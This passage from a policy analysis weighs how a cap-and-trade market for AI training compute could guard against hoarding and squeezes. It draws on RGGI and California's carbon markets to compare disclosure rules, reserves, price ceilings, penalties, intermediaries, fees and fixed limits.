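If holdings of spare allowances were public, a small developer would know whom to ask for them, and outside researchers could check the monitor's conclusions. RGGI's unexplained large holding shows why that would be useful. But publishing positions would also help developers coordinate, and it would reveal when a rival was about to start a large run.

Regulators often publish data without names. RGGI lists the companies that might bid in an auction and, separately, how many allowances each unnamed winner bought. Matching 46 winners to 69 possible bidders would be hard, but in a market with five developers, anyone who knew roughly how much compute each one used could probably match every purchase to its buyer.

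The CFTC publishes its weekly reports on futures traders' positions only for products in which more than 20 firms have reportable positions, so a market with five holders would not qualify.

European-style disclosure rules would cause similar trouble. A failed training run could free up enough allowances to move the price, so the developer would have to announce it. The announcement would help small buyers, but it would also help the developer's competitors.

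California, by contrast, bars firms from revealing whether they plan to bid, how much they will bid for or what they are willing to pay. This rule would have prohibited Telekom Austria's announcement before the 2000 frequency auction. Such a rule would be useful in a compute market because it applies even when prosecutors can't prove an agreement.

A reasonable compromise would be to give the regulator full data and publish total holdings and auction prices immediately, then publish each developer's position about a year later. By then the positions would be of little use to a rival planning its next run, but researchers could still use them to look for hoarding.

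### Reserves and price ceilings

A squeeze occurs when firms urgently need allowances and a few holders can dictate the price. Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update* (2025) reports that RGGI prices rose to record levels in late 2025 amid speculation that several traders were struggling to obtain allowances they had promised to deliver in December. Nobody has shown that anyone deliberately caused the price rise, and Potomac Economics found no anti-competitive conduct.

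Prices rose much further in 2026, with futures reaching $55.65 on 4 May (Xpansiv, *RGGI Market Update*, 2026). Four days later, the states announced that there were about 60 million surplus allowances and that they might reconsider the rules if auction prices stayed high (RGGI, 2026). Futures fell after the announcement, then rose again, and the June auction cleared at $35.

RGGI has a reserve for such cases. The states sell a fixed number of extra allowances when the auction price passes a trigger, set at $18.22 for 2026. According to RGGI (2026), bidders bought all 7.85 million in March, so none were left for June. Even when full, the reserve was only about a fifth of what the one large investor probably held. From 2027, the states will offer up to 23.5 million extra allowances a year at two trigger prices.

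Once California's ordinary reserves are empty, CARB sells compliance units at a ceiling price, with no limit on the total number sold. The price was $65 in 2021 and rises each year by 5% plus inflation. Firms can buy only the units they need to meet the next deadline, so they can't hoard them. These sales can take emissions above the cap, and under the 2026 changes the state no longer has to spend the revenue on equivalent cuts elsewhere.

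In a compute permit market, suppose a developer keeps ten of the 100 allowances idle to delay a rival that would pay up to $30 million for each. If the regulator offers to sell allowances at $15 million each to any developer that is short for an approved run, the rival can buy ten and start on time. The holder then can't charge more than $15 million per allowance or delay the rival by refusing to sell. But if the holder later uses its own ten, developers will have done 110 units of training under a cap of 100. The regulator could prevent this by setting aside ten of the 100 as a reserve for these sales, though the reserve could then run out, as RGGI's did.

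A penalty works like a price ceiling if paying it replaces the duty to surrender a permit, because no firm would pay more than the penalty for a permit. The penalty also has to be high enough to make firms comply. Chavez and Stranlund show that for a small firm, the penalty for one missing permit must be at least the permit price. A large buyer needs a higher penalty because each permit it buys makes the others more expensive. In the earlier example where the large trader starts with no permits, the price is 2/3, but the penalty has to be at least 4/3. The regulator should also audit a large buyer more often than a small firm, but it can't work out how much more often without knowing the other firms' costs.

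A penalty that replaces the duty to surrender permits acts as a price ceiling, so developers can exceed the safety cap by paying it. Without a price ceiling, though, a developer caught in a squeeze might pay almost anything for permits.

### An intermediary or a wider market

*Mitigating market power under tradeable permits*, a discussion paper from the German research institute ZEW, also addresses this problem. One possible remedy is an intermediary between large traders and the rest of the market. In a simple version, a public body buys and sells permits at a price it announces, so no trader can move the price by trading less.

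In the example where a large seller starts with both permits, an intermediary would get the efficient result by setting the price at 1. The seller would sell one permit, and the fringe would buy it. At a price of 1.2, the seller would sell the intermediary 1.2 permits, but the fringe would buy only 0.8. At a price of 0.8, the fringe would want 1.2 permits, but the seller would offer only 0.8.

The intermediary therefore needs money and spare permits to cover its mistakes. It could adjust the price whenever it built up a surplus or ran short, but a large seller that knew this could hold back permits to make it raise the price. An intermediary also can't make a developer sell. A developer that wanted to delay its rivals would still refuse, knowing that one of them would end up with the permits.

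Regulators could instead let more kinds of participant trade. Acworth, Kuneman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Influence of market structures and market regulation on the carbon market* that rules on who may trade affect how easily firms can trade and how well prices reflect costs. RGGI's investors often buy allowances at auction and sell them later to power companies, which helps those that need allowances between auctions. But RGGI's largest surplus belonged to a firm that the monitor classed as an investor, so a compute regulator would need to limit financial firms' holdings as well.

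Extending the cap to more users of compute would add participants who need allowances for their own use, but it would also weaken control over frontier training. Suppose frontier developers use 100 units and other companies use another 100. Under a joint cap of 200, frontier developers could buy the other companies' allowances and train well beyond 100 units.

### Fees and limits without trading

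If developers paid a fixed fee per unit of training, they would have no allowances to hoard and no allowance price to manipulate. In the five-developer example, each developer would choose the same amount of training under a fee of $10 million per unit as it would in an efficient market. The regulator wouldn't have to know what training was worth to each developer.

However, a fee doesn't limit the total. If better methods made each unit of training worth $3 million more to every developer, each would use three more units, or 15 in all. Under a cap, the allowance price would instead rise to $13 million and the amount of training would stay the same. A regulator could keep raising the fee, but it would always be reacting to training that had already happened.

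Limits that developers can't trade would also prevent manipulation of the allowance market, and they would fix the total. The regulator would know in advance how much any one developer could train. But the five developers would lose the $20 million they could have gained from trade, though this loss would matter less if they would have refused to sell to each other anyway. The regulator would also have to revise the limits whenever the developers' needs changed, and developers would lobby over every revision.
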